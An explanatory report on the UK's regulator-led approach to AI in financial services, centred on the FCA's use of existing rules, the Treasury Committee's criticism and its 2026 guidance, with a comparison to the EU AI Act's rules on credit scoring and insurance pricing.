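# The UK Financial Conduct Authority and Britain's regulator-led approach to AI

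## What is the UK's regulator-led model for AI, and where does the FCA fit?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. These firms include high-street banks, insurers, payday lenders, fund managers and financial advisers. The FCA also oversees much of what they do with artificial intelligence, because Britain has no general AI statute and no AI regulator. Since March 2023, governments of both main parties have followed a regulator-led model, in which existing regulators use their own powers to oversee AI in their own fields, guided by five shared, non-binding principles.

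Parliament set the FCA's objectives and powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA's strategic objective is to ensure that the relevant markets function well. Its three operational objectives are to secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system, and promote effective competition in consumers' interests. In 2023 Parliament added a secondary objective, to help the British economy grow and compete abroad. This gives the FCA a statutory reason to welcome useful technology, including AI, as well as to police it.

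The FCA has broad powers. A firm that wants to lend to consumers, sell insurance or carry on another regulated activity must first get permission from the FCA (banks and insurers get it from another regulator, with the FCA's consent). It must then keep meeting minimum standards called the Threshold Conditions. The FCA also writes legally binding rules for authorised firms. If a firm breaks them, the FCA can restrict its business, make it compensate customers or fine it, and the Act sets no limit on the fine.

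The FCA's sister regulator is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The PRA supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms for financial soundness, such as whether they hold enough capital to absorb losses. The FCA supervises the same firms for conduct, and most other financial firms for both conduct and soundness. The Bank oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole. Both the PRA and the FCA can therefore take an interest in a bank's credit-scoring model, the PRA to check whether the bank is misjudging its risks and the FCA to check whether it is treating applicants fairly. The law firm Goodwin (2024) describes the two regulators as jointly leading on AI in finance.

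### The white paper of March 2023

The model dates from the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Ministers recognised that financial regulation, equality law, data protection and product safety law already covered many uses of AI. They were concerned that some risks fell between regulators and that businesses reported conflicting demands from several at once. They gave the example of a fictional insurer that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law may all apply, and the insurer delays the product because it cannot work out how to comply. The proposed remedy was clearer guidance, ideally issued jointly by the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

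The government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It gave no rigid legal definition of AI, but described it by two traits: adaptivity, meaning that a system infers patterns its programmers did not spell out, and autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. It also did not assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop carries very different risks from a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis, and the regulator that knows the setting is best placed to assess those risks. The government therefore reasoned that a new cross-sector AI regulator would only get in the way of the existing ones.

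What the regulators received in common was a set of five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an organisation is using AI, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
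- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

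The principles had no legal force. The government argued that new statutory requirements could hold back innovation and would make it slower to respond as the technology changed, and it wanted more evidence before legislating. It acknowledged that the non-statutory approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm therefore gained nothing from the white paper beyond what the law already provided.

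The government proposed central support functions to keep a dozen or more regulators from interpreting the same five principles in different ways. Officials would monitor how well the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, support test environments for new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep the British approach workable alongside foreign ones. These functions would sit inside government, at least at first.

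In the white paper, ministers also said they expected to legislate after a trial period, when parliamentary time allowed, to place regulators under a duty to have "due regard" to the principles. In British public law, such a duty requires a body to consider something properly before it decides, but does not dictate the decision. A regulator could weigh a principle, conclude that its sector needed no action, and still comply. The government proposed the duty partly because some regulators had said they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all. It reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

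### What the government added in February 2024

The consultation drew 409 written responses. Most respondents to the question on the due-regard duty supported it. Nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and about a third wanted further targeted legislation, often to widen regulators' powers. The UK government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the principles non-statutory and put the duty under review.

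In the meantime, ministers asked the FCA, the Bank of England and eleven other regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their strategic approaches to AI by 30 April 2024. They made the same request of a product safety office within government. Each update was to cover the steps the regulator was taking in line with the white paper, the AI risks in its sector, how its current skills compared with those it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months. Ministers would use the plans to help decide whether the duty was necessary.

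The government also announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills and tools, which would have been about £700,000 each if split evenly among the fourteen bodies. That amount would help a small regulator but make little difference to the FCA, which had already recruited more than 75 data scientists.

The UK government published guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), alongside the response. It describes the principles as voluntary and leaves their use to each regulator's discretion. An important qualification for finance is that parts of the guidance might not apply to regulators with a "technology agnostic" approach, whose rules do not depend on the technology a firm uses, if those regulators are themselves satisfied that their existing framework deals adequately with AI.

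The government did, however, set out a case for future binding rules on the few developers of what it called highly capable general-purpose AI, the large models on which many other products run. A flaw in one such model can cause harm in several sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit covers it. Existing law tends to apply to the organisation that uses a system, which may be poorly placed to find or fix a fault that began with the developer. Developers might not keep voluntary commitments while racing to release more capable systems. The government suggested that the rules could apply above a threshold based on the computing power used in training and on tests of capability. It would legislate only if existing legal powers and voluntary measures proved inadequate.

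This was a concession that the regulator-led model had limits, but it applied only to the top of the supply chain. Sector regulators would keep making the rules for the use of AI in their fields, and a bank that bought a model would still answer to the FCA for how it used that model.

### The FCA's answer

The FCA replied on 22 April 2024, eight days before the deadline. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, announced the reply in a speech at a techUK conference, according to the industry body's *The Financial Conduct Authority announces its approach to regulating AI*. The Bank of England and the PRA replied the same day in a separate letter to ministers. They also welcomed the government's approach, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

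In its *AI Update*, the FCA called itself "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused". Its rules do not usually require or forbid particular technologies. It assesses and acts on the risk that a firm's use of a technology poses to consumers and markets. The FCA welcomed the five principles, showed which of its existing rules covered similar ground to each, and concluded that its framework supported them "in many ways". It argued that many of the risks of AI are not unique to AI and that existing law can deal with them.

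The Update is a statement of approach. It did not make or change any rules, so firms cannot breach it. It is also a self-assessment. The FCA described itself as technology-agnostic, which placed it among the regulators that the February guidance had excused from parts of the exercise, and then found its own framework broadly sound. That finding may well be right, but the Update is weak evidence for it.

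The FCA said it would consider changing its rules if the evidence supported it, but it did not commit to any changes. In the foreword, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, wrote that "Regulation will have to adapt as well", and said the testing and explainability of complex models might need more attention. For the next 12 months, the FCA mostly planned research and experiments. It would study how firms were using AI and run a third survey of machine learning in finance with the Bank of England. It would explore an "AI Sandbox", a controlled setting in which firms could test systems before using them with customers, and would use more AI in its own surveillance of scams and markets. It would also research deepfakes with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

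The four regulators in the forum also promised a pilot AI and Digital Hub, a single place where a business could get advice on rules that spanned their remits. Of the measures listed, this came closest to solving the fictional insurer's problems. The pilot's initial term ended in April 2025. *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's guide to UK AI regulation lists two successors: an advice service on priority topics, such as AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, and a prototype library of the four regulators' guidance.

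### The duty that never arrived

The trial period is now well into its fourth year, and Parliament has not enacted the due-regard duty. The Conservative government that proposed the duty lost office in July 2024, and the Labour government that followed has kept to the non-statutory approach, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. In June 2026 a speaker in a parliamentary debate was still arguing for a short law to give regulators such a duty, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026). In September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers had since conceded, in connection with the most advanced systems, that the existing framework may not always be enough. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a statute and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI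 Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). But at the start of December the government's position was that international agreement should come before any dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### What "non-statutory" means in finance

Firms regulated by the FCA must follow its rules when they use AI, even though the government's AI policy is non-statutory. Those rules rest on an Act of Parliament. The white paper's five principles are addressed to regulators, and the FCA can decide how much weight to give them. If a lender's scoring model treats a group of customers badly, the lender cannot defend itself by arguing that the white paper's fairness principle is optional, because the FCA would rely on its own rules. These include the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms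 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA says in its Update that firms using AI remain responsible for complying with its rules.

For the same reason, the missing duty probably matters less in finance than elsewhere. The 2000 Act already obliges the FCA to have regard to a list of regulatory principles, including that any burden on a firm should be proportionate to its benefits. Adding the five AI principles to that list would give the FCA more to consider and explain, but would not by itself change banks' obligations.

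A second fictional company in the government's white paper sells software that shortlists job applicants. Here the government again promised joint guidance, with the Equality and Human Rights Commission taking a leading part. The Commission enforces equality law across the economy, but employers don't need a licence from it to hire people, and it cannot write binding rules for them or fine them for discriminating. An employer who ignores its guidance mainly risks action in the courts. The FCA, by contrast, decides who may enter much of its market, can write new rules without waiting for a bill, and can punish breaches itself. Customers can also take complaints for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can award compensation.

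If leaving AI to existing regulators works anywhere, it should work in finance. The FCA is therefore the most favourable example of the model, but not a very representative one. Good results there would be little evidence that the model works in recruitment or other fields where the regulator has fewer tools, while a serious gap in finance would be hard to blame on a weak regulator.

The white paper does not require the FCA to use its powers to investigate a particular model, issue guidance on explainability or write a rule about AI. Without the due-regard duty, the FCA does not even have to show that it considered the principles before deciding not to act. A company that trains a large model and sells it to banks does not normally need FCA authorisation, so the FCA usually has to deal with the model through the bank that bought it.

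## How does the FCA apply its existing rules to AI, and are they clear enough?

The FCA's rulebook has no chapter on AI, so its AI Update matched existing rules to the government's five principles. The broadest of these rules are the Principles for Businesses, a dozen short duties such as conducting business with due skill, care and diligence. More detailed rules cover management, resilience and complaints.

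| Government principle | Main FCA rules | What they require of a firm that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Principles for Businesses; systems and controls; operational resilience | Manage the system's risks, including those from outside suppliers, and keep important services running within set limits on disruption |
| Transparency and explainability | Consumer Duty; duty to communicate clearly | Deal with customers honestly and give them information they can understand |
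| Fairness | Consumer Duty; duty to treat customers fairly | Offer fair value, avoid foreseeable harm and check how different groups of customers fare |
| Accountability and governance | Senior Managers Regime; systems and controls | Make named senior people answerable for their parts of the business |
| Contestability and redress | Complaints rules; Financial Ombudsman Service | Investigate complaints, normally reply within eight weeks, and tell customers they can go to the Ombudsman |

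Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers they can close a fixed-term savings account early for free, when the bank charges for it. The bank has misled its customers and caused them foreseeable harm, so it has probably breached the Consumer Duty. If it never tested the chatbot properly, it may also have breached the rules on systems and controls. A senior manager is accountable for that part of the business, and customers can complain and try to recover the charge. The same rules would apply if the wrong answer came from a leaflet or a badly briefed employee.

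The FCA's rules match the white paper's transparency principle less closely. Under that principle, people should know when and why an organisation is using AI. The FCA's rules mainly concern whether customers understand the product, and the Update acknowledged that they do not specifically address the explainability of AI systems. A lender could describe a loan clearly without mentioning that a model had set the price, although data protection law partly fills this gap. This also makes redress harder, because customers who do not know what a model did have little on which to base a complaint.

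On fairness, the Consumer Duty covers only retail customers and does not entitle them to a product. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, discussed these limits in *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators. He said stronger data might put people from certain communities at risk of exclusion. He called this "a social policy question", since the FCA cannot force insurers to insure or lenders to lend in particular areas.

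The safety rules also have gaps. The operational resilience rules apply to banks, insurers and other larger or more critical firms, while most small lenders and advisers have only the general duties. Firms must also manage the risks of AI they buy, which is hard if the supplier reveals little about it. During 2025, the FCA discussed cyber and technology risks with around 140 firms. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) summarises the FCA's finding that firms struggled to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fitted the firms' own risk frameworks. The FCA set no new expectations when it published the findings.

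### The FCA's case against AI rules

Geale appeared before the Committee on 15 October 2025 with Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu argued that AI would change too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If the FCA had copied other jurisdictions, she said, it might already be reconsidering its rules. She gave the example of credit, which some regimes class as a high-risk use of AI. A regulator might have wanted to keep algorithms out of lending decisions altogether, she said, but the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers doing better with them. The EU AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, imposes duties on AI credit scoring but does not ban it, so her example is not a strong argument against that law.

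Geale argued that most of the risks are older than AI. For example, firms already depended on outside suppliers. AI could increase that risk, but the FCA had tools to deal with it. Geale also said that supervisors do not need to inspect a model's code. They can ask what a product was designed to do, look at what customers get, and check the controls in between. Geale added that firms were adopting AI cautiously because the Senior Managers Regime put somebody "on the hook".

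Some evidence suggested that firms were being cautious. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that firms had described roughly 70% of their AI uses as low-impact in a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA. But firms have since begun to deploy AI agents that can act on their own.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has taken a similar line. The law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) cites his remarks at a Financial Times banking summit, along with the FCA's evidence to MPs, as an attempt to balance innovation with consumer protection and financial stability. Rusu was blunter in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, an April 2026 speech to financial technology firms, where she said, "And finally, on AI policy: no new rules." She had been less absolute before the Committee, where she declined to predict that the FCA would never need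 AI regulation.

The argument about speed is stronger against an Act of Parliament than against FCA rules, which the FCA can amend itself after consultation. It is also stronger against detailed technical rules than against simple, lasting duties. For example, a rule that firms must tell customers when a model has made an important decision about them would not go out of date when new models appear.

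A more serious drawback of judging firms by outcomes is that customers may suffer a bad outcome before anyone acts. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the FCA would notice a rogue piece of data early, and Geale did not think it would. He said the FCA would look for unexpected results and expect the firm to put them right, then deal with the cause. This approach is sensible when harm shows up quickly and the firm can compensate customers for it. It offers less protection against harm that few customers would notice, such as a slightly worse price.

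The FCA offers firms help with testing in place of rules. Its AI Lab includes the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can build and try out systems using synthetic data and computing tools from the chipmaker Nvidia, and AI Live Testing, for firms whose systems are ready for real markets. By October 2025 more than 132 firms had applied to the sandbox and about 50 to Live Testing. Rusu told the Committee that the FCA accepts around 30% of applicants. In its feedback statement on Live Testing, the FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report after roughly 12 months. Rusu named eight participants for the second cohort, including Barclays, UBS, Experian and Lloyds/Scottish Widows. She also said firms had told the FCA that the Lab helped cut their development time from a year to three months. But the FCA chooses participants partly for the promise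 of their projects, so their experience may not be typical. The FCA can learn a good deal about AI from the Lab, but it regulates around 50,000 firms, according to Geale, and most of them will learn from the Lab only what the FCA decides to publish.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee was not persuaded. It heard from financial firms, academics and the regulators, and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January. The Committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It also complained that firms had to work out for themselves how the existing rules applied to AI.

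About 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, according to the 2024 survey, though that figure is probably too low by now. The Bank of England has said that it and the FCA will run a new edition in 2026.

Parts of the industry also complained about a lack of clarity. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the trade body TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to specific uses of AI, particularly where an unregulated technology company supplies the system. Some of its members wanted the FCA to publish worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

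The Bank heard a more favourable view when it and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022. Many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, though some thought live guidance or examples of best practice could help. Both views can be right, because a firm may be confident that the rules let it use a model and still not know how much testing they require. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* also reports concern that confusion over the rules could hold back adoption. If so, vague rules are a problem even for a regulator that wants firms to use more AI.

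The Committee made three main recommendations:

- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes.
- The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI.
- By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would let financial regulators oversee their services to the sector.

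None of the Committee's three recommendations calls for an AI statute. The FCA can already issue guidance, the regulators can already run stress tests, and Parliament has given the Treasury the power to designate suppliers. The Committee criticised how the authorities used the regulator-led model but did not ask Parliament to replace it. A select committee's recommendations are not binding, so it could not force the authorities to act.

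### Can a manager answer for a model that nobody can explain?

The request for guidance on senior managers grew out of a dispute at the October hearing. John Grady MP cited the view of Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, that even the people who build an AI system do not fully know what goes on inside it. In the 2024 survey, about 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partially. Grady asked whether the FCA should create a senior management role dedicated to AI.

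Geale did not think it was necessary. "'I did not understand it' is not a defence," he told the Treasury Committee, because managers should understand what they are deploying or what they want to achieve with it. The existing framework made someone responsible, whether the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit concerned.

The two kinds of understanding that Geale mentioned are very different. A manager may be unable to say why a model gave a particular answer but still know what the model is for, how often it goes wrong and who can switch it off. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, suggested at the same hearing that understanding must be almost complete for a material risk but can be lower for a small one. He said an AI research assistant is much less risky than an AI trading agent.

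This is a reasonable answer to Wachter's point. Managers are already responsible for traders whose thoughts they cannot read, and they supervise them by setting limits and checking results. The comparison is imperfect, because a trader can be questioned, while a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Still, it suggests that accountability does not require a full explanation.

When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can hold the responsible senior manager to account if it proves that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who did not understand a model would not automatically be guilty or excused, because the case would depend on which steps counted as reasonable. Geale's answer did not settle questions such as whether a manager must refuse a model whose supplier will not say how it was trained, how much testing is enough, and how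 often the firm should repeat the tests after the supplier changes the model. These questions matter to managers because the FCA can fine or ban them.

### The replies of April 2026

Parliament published the official replies on 16 April as the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank rejected the "wait and see" charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), pointed to the principles for managing models it issued to banks in 2023, its meetings with firms, and an AI consortium it runs with the FCA. The Bank thought firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

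The Bank agreed with the aim of AI stress tests but did not commit to a separate AI exercise. It was analysing economic scenarios involving AI and working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with overseas counterparts to find out when AI trading agents might all move in the same direction and worsen a market shock. Most of this work was research into possible shocks, and it did not yet test whether individual firms could withstand one.

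The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA listed its contacts with industry and the services of the AI Lab, and said its 2024 Update had set out how the rules applied, an explanation the Committee had already found insufficient. Five days later, in the speech in which Rusu ruled out new rules, she said the FCA would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

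### What the FCA published in October and November

The FCA published the examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on supervision, discussions with industry and the AI Lab. Its three main subjects are the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA paper also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

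The FCA thus met the Committee's deadline and covered both subjects it had asked about. Lawyers disagree about whether the paper is clear enough. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an article about gaps in senior managers' accountability. Latham & Watkins found the paper more useful, and advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with its examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

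Both assessments can be right. Examples help a firm whose system resembles one of them. They do not set a minimum standard, so a firm with an unusual system still has to reason from the general rules. Firms cannot breach an example, but a supervisor may well ask why they departed from it. Examples can therefore change firms' behaviour much as a rule would, without the public consultation and published cost-benefit analysis that the FCA must normally complete before making a rule.

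The FCA published the second publication, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. It deals with AI agents that can, for example, move money or arrange a loan. Shortly before, the FCA and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Albu (2026) describes the FCA's page in detail in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.

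The page repeats that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether they built the system or bought it. It goes further than Geale did by adding that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. A manager could meet that standard without being able to explain the model's inner workings. This is a useful answer to Grady's question, but it does not settle how much testing or evidence is enough.

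The page is less definite about customers who send their own agents to deal with a bank. The FCA tells firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. These are the right questions, but the page doesn't explain who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

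### Enforcement

Published enforcement decisions could supply some of the missing detail, because they set out what a particular firm or manager should have done. In October 2025 Geale told the Committee that he knew of no case in which the FCA had intervened specifically over a firm's management of AI, and of no concluded enforcement action over the transparency that the Consumer Duty requires. The closest precedent he offered was FCA action against a provider of high-cost, short-term credit that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. He did not name the lender.

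Geale pointed out that the FCA can change firms' behaviour without taking enforcement action. When it found that savings providers were not explaining customers' options clearly enough, it pressed them to improve, and savers moved money into better accounts. But private pressure on one firm gives others little idea of what the rules require. In October 2026 Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had found failings in how more than 200 financial companies used AI, and that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement.

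## How do UK rules on credit scoring and insurance compare with the EU AI Act?

The EU has written the kind of AI rules that the FCA has declined to write, although lenders and insurers do not have to follow most of them until December 2027. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI according to its use, banning a few practices and putting detailed duties on uses it lists as high-risk.

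### What counts as high-risk in finance

Point 5 of the list in Annex III of the Act covers two uses that matter to banks and insurers: evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* makes an exception to the credit use for systems that detect financial fraud.

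Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons. Badly designed insurance systems can shut people out of cover or discriminate against them. Credit scores can determine whether someone gets a home, electricity or a phone contract.

The Irish law firm Arthur Cox points out that life and health cover is the only insurance-specific use that the Act treats as high-risk. Motor, home and travel insurance are not on the list, so the new duties will apply to an insurer's model for pricing life cover but not to its model for pricing car insurance.

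The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of systems that are high-risk under the AI Act and systems that are not. A score that a credit agency calculates for a lender is high-risk, even though the agency does not make the lending decision. Systems that only value a mortgaged house, or only monitor existing loans for signs of default, are not high-risk. A system that sets health insurance premiums is high-risk, but one that checks whether a health claim is valid is not. Excluding claim checks fits poorly with the Act's aims, since a wrongly refused claim can hurt a patient as much as a high premium.

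A provider can claim an exemption if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, as credit scoring does.

Lenders also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and so does not change its classification. The draft excludes systems that assess only companies from the high-risk category, even when the owner personally backs the loan. The consultant Lehtmets notes in *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* (2026)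 that the guidelines will not be binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### What the Act will require

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to:

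- identify the risks to people's health, safety and rights, and keep managing them (Article 9);
- train and test the system on relevant, representative data, and check the data for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation that shows how the system complies (Article 11);
- make the system keep automatic logs (Article 12);
- give deployers clear instructions, including the system's known limits (Article 13);
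- design the system so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14);
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure (Article 15).

The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For credit and insurance systems, the provider does this check itself. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. This is a lot of work before launch, but the provider does not need a licence.

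Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put trained staff in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Most private companies are exempt from the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, but Article 27 requires it from deployers of the credit and insurance systems in point 5. Under the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, these deployers must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, and how staff will oversee it. They must also plan how to respond to harm, including how to handle complaints, and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. British firms do not have to send the FCA anything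 similar.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the outcome. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Companies that break the main provider or deployer duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. These limits do not apply to breaches of Articles 27 or 86, so member states decide those penalties.

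### The EU also relies on financial regulators

Article 74 of the AI Act normally makes national financial supervisors, such as the Central Bank of Ireland, responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules against banks and insurers. Financial firms can use their existing governance arrangements to meet some duties, including much of the work on quality management, record-keeping and monitoring. They must still meet the requirements for the system itself, such as those on data and human oversight.

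The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although it expected that banks would have to make some effort to combine the two sets of rules. This gives some support to the FCA's view that financial law already deals with many of the risks of AI. But the Authority compared only legal texts and did not examine how banks treat applicants. Compatible rules may also protect applicants from different things. For example, a model can predict a bank's losses well, as banking law requires, and still treat one group of applicants unfairly.

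### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 6 to 27 but not Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes credit scoring high-risk has not yet taken effect, so an applicant would struggle to rely on the right before December 2027.

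Most of the duties are the same as before. The main changes for finance are that:

- lenders and insurers that use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias (the original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems);
- deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment;
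- more medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork and lower limits on fines.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. The Act will apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The original Act also exempted existing systems, but firms now have 16 more months to launch systems that qualify. According to the Omnibus, the exemption covers every copy of the same model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged credit-scoring product to new lenders in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant change.

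### The British rules

The FCA's consumer credit rules require a lender to make a reasonable assessment of a customer's creditworthiness before agreeing to a loan. The lender must consider both whether the customer can afford the repayments and whether it is likely to get its money back. The FCA has similar rules for mortgages. These rules mainly protect people from loans they cannot afford, and do little to protect them from being wrongly refused credit because of a model's output, which is one of the EU AI Act's main concerns.

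The FCA requires insurance to provide fair value, and since January 2022 it has also banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than they would charge equivalent new customers. The ban doesn't mention AI, but it applies whether a person or an algorithm sets the price. The EU AI Act has no comparable limit on what insurers may charge.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids lenders and insurers in Great Britain from discriminating against customers. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which a practice applies to everyone but puts a group, such as people of one ethnicity, at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if the firm can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A firm could break this rule by using a model that relies on postcodes, even if the model has no data on ethnicity. The Act lets insurers take account of age and disability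 when reliable evidence supports it, but has no such exception for race. Customers usually have to enforce these rights in court, and they rarely have the data to prove a pattern of disadvantage.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules on significant decisions that computers make alone. The old rules, which Britain had kept from EU law, allowed such decisions only in limited cases, such as when a contract made them necessary. The new rules allow them more widely, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. A firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Information Commissioner plans a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, with the FCA's involvement.

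### One refusal in London and Dublin

Suppose a banking group uses the same credit model in London and Dublin. Two people with identical finances apply for a personal loan, one in each city, and the model refuses both without human review.

| | London | Dublin now | Dublin, for a system launched after 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Data protection assessment; testing and controls under financial rules | Data protection assessment; testing and controls under financial rules | The same, plus Articles 9 to 15, a conformity assessment, registration and a rights assessment |
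| What the bank tells the applicant | That it made an automated decision, and how to challenge it | The same, plus an explanation of the assessment on request | The same, plus notice that it uses a high-risk AI system |
| Who hears a complaint | Financial Ombudsman Service; Information Commissioner; courts for discrimination | Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman; Data Protection Commission; Workplace Relations Commission for discrimination | The same, plus the Central Bank for breaches of the AI Act |
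| Maximum fine for the bank | No limit under FCA rules; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law | €10 million or 10% of turnover under Central Bank rules; €20 million or 4% under data protection law | The same, plus €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act |

The London column will stay the same in December 2027 unless Britain changes its own law.

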